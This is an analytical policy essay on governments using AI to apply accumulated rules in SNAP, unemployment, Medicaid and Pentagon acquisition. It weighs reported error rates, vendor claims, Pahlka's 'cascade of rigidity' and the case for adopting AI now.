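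That figure comes from the vendor. If $50 million is 5 percent of Nevada's SNAP benefits, the state pays out about $83 million a month. Correcting all $130,000 would lower the error rate by about 0.16 of a percentage point, roughly a third of what Nevada needs. That would be a useful start if an ordinary review wouldn't have found the same cases. SAS doesn't give a figure for underpayments, which count equally towards the rate. Nevada says the system hasn't led to any wrongful denials or delays, according to an investigation by the news organisation Proof News, relayed by Blake. West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same software and expects it to be fully working by early 2027.

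Florida set aside $4 million for machine learning (software that learns patterns from past cases) to find and correct wrong determinations, but didn't sign a contract with a vendor until 11 September. The state's average error rate for the year had already climbed from 14.49 percent in the figures through March to 14.61 percent in those through May. WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) suggests that the effort has increased errors instead, but these figures predate the contract, so they can't be used to judge the AI. Enrolment in July was 22 percent lower than a year before, so the figures do show that a smaller caseload isn't necessarily more accurate.

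In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that helps select claims for review in Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Staff review the selected claims and decide whether to change anything. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department says some of the model's criteria must stay confidential, so outsiders can't tell exactly what it takes into account. The department says its case reviews have saved £1.7 billion, but that figure is for the whole review programme and is not a result of the trial.

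The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that only 21 percent of these reviews find a payment error. If the model works well, that share should rise, and fewer claimants would go through a review that finds no error. The group also says that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from abroad. A model trained on past reviews could easily repeat this, because officials find more errors in the groups they examine most, and the model would learn from those records to treat the same groups as risky. The department says that equality standards apply to the trial, but it doesn't appear to have published any results.

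The harm from a wrong flag depends on whether the agency keeps paying while someone checks the claim. After California's unemployment agency bought a fraud-detection tool in December 2020, it stopped payment on 1.1 million claims that the tool had flagged as suspicious. About 600,000 of them turned out to be legitimate.

### Checking before payment

Michigan uses AI to review SNAP cases before approving them. Its Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant combines AI with fixed rules to look for errors and inconsistencies in the case file. It runs on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications. A separate tool reads scanned documents such as pay stubs and enters the figures. The department told States Newsroom that the tools flag discrepancies and that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision (*Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026).

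David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told a state Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that the tool had done 17,500 reviews in three months, far more than a person or team could do in a year, and had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* reports that the $150,000 came from about 1,500 of those reviews, though news reports often pair it with the full 17,500. That is about $100 for each of the 1,500 cases, or less than $9 per review overall if the other 16,000 found nothing. Both of Knezek's numbers are the department's own, and it hasn't said how many of the flags its caseworkers confirmed, so the errors remain potential ones.

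Knezek also said the tool would let the department scan "every single case" before payment. That would be better than sampling, because a caseworker could correct a wrong rent figure before the family received and spent money it would later have to repay. But 17,500 reviews in a quarter is far fewer than every case in a programme with over 1.4 million recipients.

In July 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan sent the department a request for records. The request, *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), asks for any test results, examples of false or fabricated output, and error rates among applicants with limited English or incomplete documents. It also asks how many of the reviewed applications ended in denial and whether Michigan sought federal approval, which the letter says SNAP guidance requires before a state uses machine learning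 to assess benefits.

The letter describes the tool as deciding cases, which goes further than anything the department has said. An answer to its question about whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output would help settle the matter. A caseworker who reads "the rent on the form doesn't match the lease" can check the lease in a minute. One who sees only a warning has to repeat the whole review or accept the warning unchecked. Michigan has reason to be careful because its earlier system for unemployment claims wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. As of November, according to Blake, officials hadn't disclosed how often the new tool flags a case incorrectly.

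Older and simpler software offers some evidence of how such checks work in practice. In 2021 Connecticut introduced a bot that read SNAP renewals, determined whether anything had changed and prepared the case for a worker. A study for the federal government found that decisions then took longer on average. Ho and colleagues report a similar effect from a bot in Georgia, though its cases may also have had fewer errors. Officials thought that poor training had left workers distrustful of the bot, so the workers redid its work. Some workers mistook the bot's notes for those of a colleague who was shirking.

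### Drafting the ruling

Nevada has gone further with a tool that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals for the referee who held the hearing. It reads the hearing transcript and case documents and looks up the relevant law. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) describes a design that retrieves information from the agency's own database and is built on the same Google platform that Michigan uses. The referee must sign the ruling before it takes effect.

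Nevada officials expected in 2024 that using AI for unemployment appeals would cut the work from three hours to five minutes. In May 2025 they said the system had made the process four times faster, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). But in March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the agency still planned to start using the system "in the coming weeks", so the 2025 claim must have rested on tests or estimates.

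Accuracy problems caused the delay. The tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed some of the documents when the agency tried it on old appeals. Christopher Sewell, the agency's director, says his staff have fixed both problems, but admits that training the tool took much longer than expected. The contract requires a 90 percent success rate, as judged by state workers, and the agency wants to do slightly better. A tool that only just met the requirement would still produce a wrong draft in one case out of ten, and the referee would have to work out which drafts were wrong.

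That checking also takes up much of the time saved. The agency says a ruling takes 15 to 35 minutes with the tool, including 10 to 30 minutes of human review. Without AI, a ruling takes anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours. The simplest appeals could therefore take longer than before, and the large savings would come from complicated ones, provided a referee can check hours of testimony and law in half an hour. Having held the hearing helps, but a referee who hasn't gone back through the evidence will struggle to notice that the draft left out a document.

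The tool's current status is unclear. *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion column also published in The Nevada Independent, says the agency has now rolled it out. There seems to be no public confirmation from officials, and no public figures on how many rulings the tool has drafted or how often referees have changed them. The pandemic backlog that prompted the project has since subsided.

### Letting the software decide

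Wisconsin let software make some decisions by itself during the pandemic. The state had a backlog of 770,000 unemployment claims, even after hiring more than 1,300 people. With Google, it trained a model on past claims to estimate how likely a claim was to deserve approval. The state used the model only for claims that were on hold because the agency couldn't verify eligibility immediately. If the score was high enough, the system lifted the hold and the state paid. Otherwise the claim went to a person, so the model never denied anyone.

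A senior official later said that the AI "taught itself all of the eligibility rules" from four million claims that people had already decided, and that "it made no mistakes". The first statement is misleading, because the model wasn't trained on the rules themselves. It had learned patterns in officials' decisions, including any habitual errors, and nobody could look up how it applied the availability requirement. If the model was also tested against past decisions, "no mistakes" could mean at most that it agreed with them.

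The model didn't do even that reliably. Ho and colleagues cite a state audit that found projected error rates between 5.5 and 26.8 percent, depending on the week, over six months of use. Federal reviews find faults in 29 to 33 percent of ordinary unemployment decisions, but they also count procedural failings such as a poor explanation, so the figures don't show that the model was more accurate than staff. The agency had tested the model before launch but refused to keep testing it, saying that only a significant change, such as a new law or policy, would call for more tests, although federal rules for the programme were changing every few weeks at the time.

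The state credited the model with clearing the backlog in a month. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the model lifted only about 22 percent of the holds the state removed while using it.

Medicaid has gone further with automation, mostly without the new kind of AI. By May 2024, 48 states could decide at least some applications on the spot, and in 28 of them software made most of those decisions. Automation can go badly wrong when nobody understands the software. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set hours of home care, told Axios that the state had used it for more than a year and a half before anyone on staff could explain how it worked.

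The 2025 budget law requires many adults on Medicaid to work or prove they are exempt, and 44 state programmes must re-examine people's eligibility by January 2027. Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* reports that six agencies have committed to using AI for this and another 21 are considering it. A language model can pull hours and wages from a scanned pay stub, or a diagnosis from a doctor's notes, and the agency can approve clear cases automatically. It is much harder to decide whether someone's condition is serious enough for the "medical frailty" exemption, because that requires judging the person's ability to work.

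Some of these tools produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off for eligibility. A higher cut-off removes more ineligible people but also more eligible ones. From 2029, states with a Medicaid eligibility error rate above 3 percent face penalties, and the rate counts only ineligible people who stay enrolled. States therefore have the same reason as in SNAP to prefer wrongful refusals to wrongful approvals. Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy, the Stanford researchers whose article the report summarises, want states to set the cut-off themselves rather than leave it to vendors. Thirty states plan to keep their current vendors, and sixteen of those use a company whose earlier Medicaid algorithms made enough errors to prompt complaints to the Federal Trade Commission.

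## The rules of defence programmes, and AI tools for reading them

The US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, has far more rules than any unemployment office. In her Senate testimony, *Jennifer Pahlka on harnessing AI to improve government services and customer experience* (2024), Pahlka estimated that its policies were as long as 100 copies of *War and Peace*. That is nearly 60 million words, or about two years of full-time reading. The rules cover purchasing, the software allowed on Pentagon networks, hiring and pay.

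The applicant under these rules is usually a company that wants a contract or an office that needs another office's approval, so mistakes tend to cause delays, higher prices or systems that don't work. This harm is harder to spot than a wrongly refused SNAP claim because no one files an appeal when a website launches a year late, though a company that loses a competition can protest.

Outsiders also can't read much of the text. Anyone with a calculator can check the Oklahoma family's SNAP benefit against a published regulation, but defence documents are scattered across separate networks and open to different groups of staff, according to the code page for dod-advana's *gamechanger*, a Pentagon search tool. Tradewind AI, the Pentagon's marketplace for AI products, warns its users that a related tool for searching contracts may hold bids and other information that staff are forbidden to disclose.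 The Department of War Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026), which concerns the data platform behind both tools, is public only with redactions.

The rules piled up partly because of earlier attempts to fix the same problems. *Recommendation 16*, which an expert panel on defence buying published in 2018, describes nearly 20 years of efforts to modernise the Pentagon's business systems. Congress and department leaders kept adding oversight bodies and more complex buying rules, until the programmes couldn't keep pace with commercial technology. *The Future of Space Force Software Acquisitions*, by two Space Force officers and a colleague (Barasha, Jung and Chong), lists rigid processes among the causes of cost overruns and delays in military software.

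### The cascade of rigidity

Pahlka argues that much of the rigidity develops after lawmakers pass a law. In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024), she describes how each level of an agency interprets a flexible law a little more strictly than the level above, until the people at the bottom have no discretion left. Her main example is the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), which covers the security of federal computer systems.

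FISMA has a list of about 300 security measures, called controls. A competent team is supposed to choose the ones that suit its system, then concentrate on implementing and testing them. But government technologists say they routinely have to implement all 300 before they can launch anything.

This happens because even a simple website needs signatures from officials at several levels. Suppose the team decides that controls 210 to 244 are irrelevant and convinces its own manager. The next official up probably knows less about software and has to take the team's word for it. So does the one after that, who may never have met the team. Compliance officers have good reason to insist on the full list, because if hackers break in later, nobody will care why the team left out those 35 controls.

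Everyone has to accept the shorter list, or the full one applies. If five officials each had an 80 percent chance of agreeing, and decided independently, the shorter list would be accepted only about a third of the time. The full list can add months or even years to a project. It also takes time away from testing, so Pahlka thinks the practice makes systems less secure.

Her account relies on what technologists report, and she doesn't count how many systems had to meet all 300 controls. The compliance officers also have a point, since a team in a hurry can persuade itself that an inconvenient control doesn't matter. But the full list is a poor safeguard against that, because an official who can't tell which controls are relevant probably can't tell whether the team has implemented them well either.

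Hiring has had the same problem. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other security researchers in a contest run by the Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists at the Pentagon. The team encouraged him to apply for a job, but a human resources officer couldn't match the programming tools on his résumé to the vague wording of the job description, and rejected him. When the team intervened, he was told to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and try again. He got the job only after increasingly senior officials stepped in. People can therefore be wrongly refused under defence rules too, and most applicants don't have insiders to complain for them.

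The law requires agencies to hire on merit. To guard against favouritism, agencies have let only human resources staff screen applicants for so long that many officials believe the law forbids experts from taking part. In Statecraft's *How to Actually Implement a Policy*, Pahlka says that experts assessed candidates in a successful pilot without any change in the law. The approach has spread slowly, partly because of "little rules" that have built up in agency hiring manuals.

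Rules about AI can go through the same cascade. As federal guidance on AI's risks began to appear, an official running a healthcare data programme told researchers that some programmes submitting data couldn't use "algorithms", which would have ruled out basic mathematical analysis. Someone eventually corrected the mistake, but Pahlka expects many more like it.

### The enterprise service bus

Pahlka's other well-known example is an enterprise service bus requirement that may never have existed. *Enterprise Service Bus Requirement in the US Government*, by corinfinite, reproduces the account she gave in a 2023 New York Times interview.

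The defence company Raytheon had an Air Force contract to write software for the next generation of GPS satellites. Matthew Weaver, a friend of Pahlka's who went to help, found the team stuck on getting data from the satellites to the ground stations. There was a simple, standard way to do this, but the team was sending the data through an enterprise service bus, a bulky piece of software for connecting different systems. Moving the data from the simple format into the bus and back out took so long that the transfers failed. The team had spent months trying to fix this.

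Weaver asked why they didn't remove the service bus. Raytheon said the Air Force required it, the Air Force said the Department of Defense required it, and the department pointed to the Federal Enterprise Architecture, a government-wide framework for coordinating agencies' technology plans. The framework grew out of the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996, in which Congress told agencies to plan their technology better. The framework called for systems that could work together and included the service bus as one example of how to achieve this.

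The story is second-hand, and Pahlka doesn't quote the documents, so it's hard to tell at which level the example became a requirement. Bain and Tsang (2024) also describe the bus as something officials had "long considered a necessary contracting requirement". But the Niskanen Center, where Pahlka is a fellow, first published their article, so their account may not be independent.

### What an AI reader would have done

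No one seems to have tested an AI system on either case. The way these systems work suggests that the results would probably have differed between the two.

Suppose an Air Force official had asked an AI assistant whether the contract needed a service bus. Its search would mostly have returned passages about service buses, which are common in later documents. A MITRE paper on an Air Force support system, for example, discusses the system's existing bus and plans an "extension cord" for it. The framework mentioned the bus only as an example. The Act, as Pahlka describes it, was about planning, so a search for "service bus" would probably miss it. The assistant could easily have answered yes, with citations, because the best evidence against the requirement was its absence from the original law.

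The official would probably have got a much better result by giving the model the contract requirement and asking it to trace the requirement back through each document, quoting the words that made it compulsory. Given all the documents, a current model would have a good chance of noticing that the chain ended in "for example". But someone would have had to suspect the requirement before thinking to make this request.

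The right answer also depends on who is asking. Raytheon's engineers had to provide the bus because their contract required it, regardless of what the framework meant. The Air Force's contracting officer could have changed the contract. If an assistant had told both of them that the bus was required, it would have been correct about Raytheon's obligations but not the Air Force's.

In the security case, the developers already knew they were supposed to have a choice, so an assistant that found this discretion in the original text would have told them nothing new. It might have given a nervous official something to cite, but an AI's advice that a control could be skipped isn't much of a defence after a break-in. If the team had asked what it needed for approval, the accurate answer would have been all 300 controls. A model trained on past approvals would learn the full list as the rule, because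 nearly all of them included it.

So an AI reader would probably have enforced the rigid practice in both cases unless told to question it. Bain and Tsang warn that a language model's simplification could lose decades of legal nuance, but suggest that in a case like the service bus, losing some detail would help. That's true with hindsight, but a model would have to identify which detail was useless, and a search that returns mostly later documents wouldn't show that.

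### GAMECHANGER

The Pentagon's best-known attempt to solve this problem was originally meant to do much more than a search engine. Brookings' *GAMECHANGER* describes how Jacqueline Tame, a Pentagon employee, had watched counterterrorism planners wait for answers from distant lawyers who lacked the facts. She wanted a tool that would take the details of a mission and report which actions the rules allowed, which they didn't, and which needed a lawyer. It would also have found policies that were out of date or contradicted each other.

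The Pentagon built the tool with the contractor Booz Allen, and it cost between $8 million and $15 million from 2019 to 2024. Tame moved to a more senior post in 2019, and the team settled for "a DOD policy Google". GAMECHANGER went live in May 2020. It found policy documents and mapped the documents each one cited, but didn't summarise or reconcile them.

That left the interpretation to the reader. In a case like the service bus, a curious official could have used the map to follow the citations back to the source. But the tool could show only the documents it held. Advana, the data platform it ran on, had no power to make offices hand over their policies, and although the team secured 53 sources, the collection remained incomplete. The Defense Logistics Agency's *GAMECHANGER* (2024), a promotional fact sheet, nevertheless said the tool would support users in "ending the cycle of conflict-laden,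 redundant, or gapped policy". The tool could help a person look for conflicts, but the team had dropped the plan to have software find them.

By 2025 GAMECHANGER had about 21,000 users, and those Brookings interviewed liked it. One manager estimated that checking a policy's references took three hours by hand and "probably" ten minutes with the tool. A member of the development team gave a much larger estimate of about 1,400 hours per policy, on the grounds that a review takes seven hours and more than 50 organisations often do one. But seven hours times 50 is 350, and reaching 1,400 would take 200 organisations. The estimate also counts the whole review as time to save, although a search engine only shortens the time spent finding documents.

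Brookings also takes a fall in the number of documents per search as a sign that the results became more accurate. That may be right, but the number would also fall if the tool missed more of the relevant documents. An easy check would be to take policies whose references experts have already compiled and count how many of those references the tool finds. No such test appears to be public.

In June 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced that it was moving GAMECHANGER's search to GenAI.mil, the department's main platform for generative AI. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said this would simplify access (CDAO, 2026). On 26 June the office shut down the old application and began adding its collection of more than 50,000 documents to Google's Gemini Enterprise. According to a second CDAO release (2026), users would have a beta version that day and the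 full version later in the summer. The office said that GAMECHANGER often cut research "from months down to hours", which is a rather different claim from a cut from three hours to ten minutes. It gave no accuracy figures for the old search or the new one.

The change also brings back part of Tame's original idea. Users can ask a language model whether the rules permit something and get an answer, whereas GAMECHANGER gave them a list of documents to read. The department doesn't appear to have published any test of those answers, though wrong answers would matter far more than a badly ordered list.

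### Contracts and security approvals

More than 1.7 million of the department's roughly three million staff have used GenAI.mil since its launch in December 2025, though that count doesn't measure how often the platform was right. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team whose job is to spread the platform further. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes another use, which is a little worrying because those reports are one of the ways Congress checks on the department.

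Contracting staff have a growing choice of tools. An earlier tool searches defence contracts using GAMECHANGER's technology, though Tradewind AI's *Advana Contract Search* calls it "an experiment only". At the end of August 2026 the department added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to GenAI.mil. Executive Gov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* says ChatGPT Mil is for document-heavy work such as policy and logistics, and Grok can help buyers with market research.

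Market research has legal weight in defence buying. DefenseScoop's opinion article *What happens inside the Pentagon is special* (2026) explains that buyers who reject commercial software must document research showing that no existing product would do, even with reasonable changes. The requirement is meant to make buyers search properly for existing products. A language model could find products that a busy buyer would have missed, but it could just as easily write a convincing justification for a decision the buyer had already made. The contracting officer still signs the contract and answers for it, but there seems to be no public evaluation of whether AI-written research is accurate or how carefully officers check it.

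A vendor's software can also end up determining policy. Pahlka told Statecraft that contractors shouldn't interpret regulations without an official beside them, because when they do, they are "essentially making policy decisions". The same probably applies to a contractor's chatbot. OpenAI's head of government sales promises "meaningful human judgment" in high-stakes decisions, but the department has said little publicly about what that involves for an ordinary purchase.

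The Pentagon is also trying AI on the security approvals that Pahlka complained about. Before a system can run on its networks, a senior official must formally accept the risk by granting an "authority to operate". Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports a pilot in which AI agents automate parts of this process. Stanley said that generative AI "could actually do a lot of the compliance tasks" and spare people from typing "massive pages of documents every time".

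If AI handled the paperwork for 300 controls, the team could spend the time on testing, which Pahlka thinks matters more. But it could also make the full list permanent, because people would have little reason to argue for cutting it to 60 if AI could write up all 300 overnight. A well-written description of a control doesn't prove that the control works, and the official who signs would have even more text to read. The department doesn't appear to have published results from the pilot or explained how the official should check what the agents produce.

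### Rewriting the acquisition rules

Meanwhile, politicians have tried to shorten the rules. At a January 2025 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025), its chairman, Roger Wicker, promoted his FORGED Act, a bill to overhaul defence buying. Sankar praised the bill in *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (2025). He is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon and would gain from easier purchasing.

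That April, an executive order directed officials to cut the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rule book for federal buying, to only the provisions required by statute or needed for sound purchasing. Agencies began using the new text before the formal process for changing the regulation, through temporary departures from the old text. The Pentagon's supplement to the regulation had to change too.

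A shorter regulation should eventually be easier for both people and AI systems to use, but the changeover makes their work harder because existing contracts generally keep the clauses they were signed with. An AI assistant therefore needs both versions of the regulation and has to know which one governs the contract in question. If its document store holds only the new text, it could tell a supplier that an old duty no longer applies when the supplier's contract still includes it.

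Deleting a requirement also won't remove it from the templates and habits of the people who apply it. Agencies kept experts out of hiring although no law required it, and the service bus ended up in a satellite contract because of an example. There seems to be no public evaluation yet of whether the shorter rules have made defence buying faster or cheaper.

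## The case for using AI now

The short-term argument for using AI starts from how people apply accumulated rules today. In steps, it goes like this:

1. People already apply these rules badly and slowly.
2. AI can apply many of them at least as well.
3. Repealing or rewriting the rules takes years.
4. Waiting harms people in need.
5. So agencies should use AI now.

Pahlka (2024) made several of these points to the Senate in *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience*. She called the status quo in many public services "frankly not worth protecting". But she accepted the case for using AI now only in part, because she thought that having AI make sense of the rules on our behalf would be very dangerous in the long term.

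### How well people do the job

Pahlka told the senators that one in six SNAP eligibility determinations was wrong in substance, and that 44 percent were wrong if procedural errors counted too. Her numbers match an official measure that, according to USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, covers only cases in which a state refused, ended or suspended a household's benefits. In fiscal 2023, 44.5 percent of those cases had at least one fault. The state's action was inaccurate in 17 percent, or about one in six. Many of the other faulty cases had an unclear notice or a late decision. One in six is still a bad error rate for decisions that deny people food benefits.

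The rate has hardly moved since. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) gives 43.81 percent for fiscal 2024, which seems to be the latest national figure. South Dakota's rate was 7 percent and Georgia's was 82 percent. For households that do receive SNAP, the payment error rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal 2025 (USDA 2026), slightly below the 10.93 percent of the year before (USDA 2025).

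Unemployment offices fell far behind when the pandemic hit. Ho and colleagues report that new claims rose to 11 to 33 times their earlier level, and that the share of first payments made within three weeks fell from about 90 percent to nearly 50. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, report that this share fell from 97 percent to below 60. Their figures probably differ because they compare only March and June 2020. Around 250,000 people waited more than 70 days for their first payment.

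Hiring more people didn't solve this. Minnesota's officials calculated that they needed about 4,000 staff instead of 1,500, and called that impractical. California hired more staff, and some tasks then took two to five times as long because experienced staff had to stop and train the newcomers.

The offices weren't doing well before the pandemic either. The federal labor department audits 60 to 100 of each state's determinations every quarter and expects three-quarters to pass. From 2010 to 2019, states met that standard only 52 percent of the time, and New Jersey, Florida and Pennsylvania met it less than 5 percent of the time.

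People can improve without AI, though. KCUR's *Kansas lowers food assistance error rate but still may face federal penalties* (2026) reports that the state's SNAP payment error rate fell from more than 12 percent in 2023 to 7.8 percent in 2026. Officials credit verification, training and better case reviews. Oklahoma's rate was 11.04 percent in fiscal 2025, but its own preliminary estimate for the first half of fiscal 2026 is 6.9 percent, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma's SNAP error rate increased, officials are working to cut it down* (2026). Its changes included training for new staff and reviews before approval. APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, points out that fiscal 2025 was nearly over when Congress passed the budget law that prompted much of this kind of work, so the national figures don't yet reflect it.

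These gains are real if the numbers hold up, but the numbers leave out refusals. In fiscal 2024, 61 percent of Oklahoma's refusals and closures had a fault. Kansas has 10 percent fewer people on SNAP than when the law took effect, and its officials haven't fully analysed why. Improvement also takes time. Oklahoma began planning in 2023 and started making changes two years later. Alaska won't finish modernising until 2028, according to KTOO's *Alaska's persistently high SNAP payment errors top nation for fourth consecutive year* (2026).

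Misread rules are only part of the problem. An expert at APHSA told CBS News that payment errors are mostly unintentional "because the policy is very complex", but Oklahoma's officials mainly blame recipients' mistakes, such as reporting changes late. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* finds that states turn down one in three applicants because they don't get through the application process, not because they are ineligible. According to FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, if an applicant can't reach a caseworker for the required interview, the state records the denial as proper.

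An AI that had read every page of the manual would refuse that applicant too. An AI that answered the phone might help more, but only if it worked. *New Technologies, Old Rights*, a Yale Law Journal article, describes claimants who already struggle with confusing phone menus and computer systems that lose their documents.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Nobody seems to have published a test of a 2026 model against caseworkers on the same real cases, so it's hard to say whether AI applies the rules at least as well as they do. In older tests, language models given the manual applied income limits well and exceptions badly. Even if AI and caseworkers were equally accurate on average, their mistakes could affect very different people.

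Suppose a state has 100,000 SNAP cases, and 5,000 of them involve an informal loan from a relative, like the sister's $200 in the Oklahoma example. The agency has decided that these loans don't count as income. Its caseworkers get 5 percent of all cases wrong for unrelated reasons, such as misreading a pay stub or forgetting a deduction. A program gets everything right except that it treats every informal loan as a gift.

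| | Caseworkers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong among the 5,000 families with loans | 250 | 5,000 |
| Wrong among the other 95,000 families | 4,750 | 0 |
| Total wrong | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

A family with a loan has a one in twenty chance of a wrong decision from a caseworker and is certain to get one from the program. If the family applies twice and sees a different caseworker each time, the chance of two wrong decisions is one in 400, but the program will make the same mistake every time. If each of the 5,000 families lost $90 a month, as the Oklahoma family would, together they would lose $5.4 million a year. Michigan's old unemployment system made similar mistakes on a large scale, and 93 percent of its fraud accusations were wrong.

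Repeated errors are at least easier to diagnose than caseworkers' mistakes, which might each have a different cause. A reviewer who checked 200 of the program's cases would expect to find about ten mistakes, all involving loans, and could probably work out the cause in a morning.

Random audits only work for common errors. Suppose the program misread a rule that affects 100 families out of 100,000. An audit of 100 random cases every quarter would have only a one in three chance of including any of those families in a year. Reviewers would have to look for unusual cases on purpose, especially since the older models did worst on exceptions.

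Human errors aren't entirely scattered. Individual slips are unlikely to produce fault rates as different as 82 percent in Georgia and 7 percent in South Dakota. Some states are probably repeating a mistake of their own, such as sending everyone the same badly worded notice. A language model that decides each case afresh may vary in ways a program doesn't, so its errors would be partly scattered and partly repeated.

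### Cowen and Pahlka on a fairer machine

On Conversations with Tyler in March 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen pressed Pahlka on whether people should accept decisions from a machine. They were discussing artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. Pahlka hoped it would take over the paperwork so that SNAP eligibility workers could talk and listen to their clients. Cowen replied that the AI could do that too, and with better judgement.

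Pahlka said that, for now, people want to know they are dealing with a human. Cowen said that people want a lot of things, and that if the AI is fairer than the human, "people should just have to deal with that". He agreed they wouldn't like it.

Pahlka didn't insist that a person decide the case, but she doubted that the chatbots of the time were good enough, and thought a caseworker's job also included showing empathy and referring people to other services. Cowen said chatbots were already great at empathy. Pahlka admitted the pace of progress was disrupting her thinking, but still wanted governments to test the technology where the risk was limited before using it widely.

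Cowen is right that wanting to deal with a human is a weak reason to give someone a worse decision. A family that gets $614 when it should get $704 has $90 less for food, however sympathetic the caseworker is. But his argument holds only "if it's indeed more fair", and average accuracy can't establish that. The program in the table is as accurate as the caseworkers, yet it gets the decision wrong every time for one group of families. Cowen was also talking about someone who is "getting money". Someone the machine turns down has a much better reason to ask how anyone knows the decision was fair.

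### Waiting for better rules

Pahlka told the senators that agencies can't reduce the burden of their rules without Congress. Congress is slow even when the parties nearly agree. KCUR reports that the Senate Agriculture Committee deadlocked on a farm bill in August 2026 because Democrats wanted to delay SNAP's new cost-sharing rules by two years and Republicans wanted to delay them by one. Congress seems unlikely to clear out ninety years of unemployment rules soon.

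Some of what gets in people's way isn't in a statute, though. An agency can usually rewrite a confusing notice by itself.

Buying AI can also take years, so an agency that decides to use it now may not have it working until 2028. Pahlka described how Jez Humble, a government technologist, tried to buy cloud computing, which customers pay for according to how much they use. But the contracting officer needed a fixed quantity. After two hours, the officer explained, "We put in an order for 100 sandbags, we get 100 sandbags." Humble eventually got his cloud services, on worse terms than a company would have had. Pahlka warned that AI would be even harder to buy this way because it changes constantly, and that many agencies can't easily get their own data back from their vendors.

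Martin and colleagues write that tens of thousands of veterans have died while waiting for approval of their applications for care. In *AI in Government*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders write that 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting for a review of their disability claims. Many of these people were already seriously ill, so the delay didn't necessarily kill them, but they died without the help they had applied for. Schneier and Sanders suggest that AI could do a preliminary review of the documents in disability claims.

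AI would shorten some waits much more than others. If an employer disputes why a job ended, an unemployment office can spend weeks waiting for replies, and AI can't make the employer answer. But many layoffs are undisputed, and software could process those claims quickly, leaving staff more time for the rest.

A fast decision also helps less when it is a refusal. A family that is wrongly refused a benefit in three minutes and never appeals may lose a year of payments, compared with three weeks of payments if the right decision had come three weeks late.

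### The cost of holding back

Waiting has drawbacks beyond the backlog. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) argues that the US government is falling behind companies in adopting AI and will probably fall further behind. Agencies have few technical staff, old systems and slow purchasing, and officials get little reward for trying something new. Companies that use AI well earn money and experience that help them use it better. The gap can grow even if the delay stays constant. If AI's abilities doubled every year, the difference in abilities between the newest AI and what an agency two years behind was using would also double every year.

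A government that delayed using AI would struggle to oversee companies with better tools than its own, and would have less bargaining power with its AI suppliers. It might also have to adopt AI in a hurry. In a crisis, an agency with some experience could expand a tested system, but one without any would have to buy and learn a new system while claims piled up. That is roughly what happened in Wisconsin during the pandemic.

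Forethought wrote its paper in April 2025. Since then, more than half of the Pentagon's staff have used the Pentagon's AI platform, so the gap may not be growing everywhere. Forethought also concedes that steady adoption could backfire by making officials want more automation than they can safely handle.

Safeguards can also slow agencies down. Martin and colleagues consider a right to opt out of any AI review. If software that checks forms for blank answers counts as AI, and many people opt out, the agency has to run two systems and everyone's claim takes longer. Martin and colleagues would match scrutiny to how much the tool decides by itself.

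Critics are more worried about who controls the tools. Faster processing helps the people in charge do what they want, which may be to pay fewer claimants. Schneier and Sanders see good uses for AI in government but think the results depend mostly on the aims of those who use it. They argue that the public should distrust the use of AI by any administration that is firing independent inspectors and ignoring transparency rules.

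SNAP gives them some support, because its payment error rate leaves out wrongful refusals. According to FRAC, states that made few wrongful refusals could earn a federal bonus until Congress abolished it in the 2018 Farm Bill. *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026) reports that SNAP participation has fallen by more than 4.5 million people since the July 2025 law. Arizona's caseload halved between January 2025 and February 2026.

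The law made other cuts to SNAP, so these figures don't show how many people lost benefits because states were trying to avoid payment errors. AI has probably had little to do with the losses so far, and banning it wouldn't change states' reasons for checking households more often. But staff time limits how many households a state can check. A tool that reviewed every case every month, and closed the ones with a document missing, would remove that limit.

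### When the argument holds

The argument already works for tasks where the answer is known and a mistake is easy to reverse, such as converting weekly pay to monthly income or noticing that an applicant forgot to attach a lease. An agency that waits for Congress to simplify the rules before using AI for these tasks delays people's applications without any benefit.

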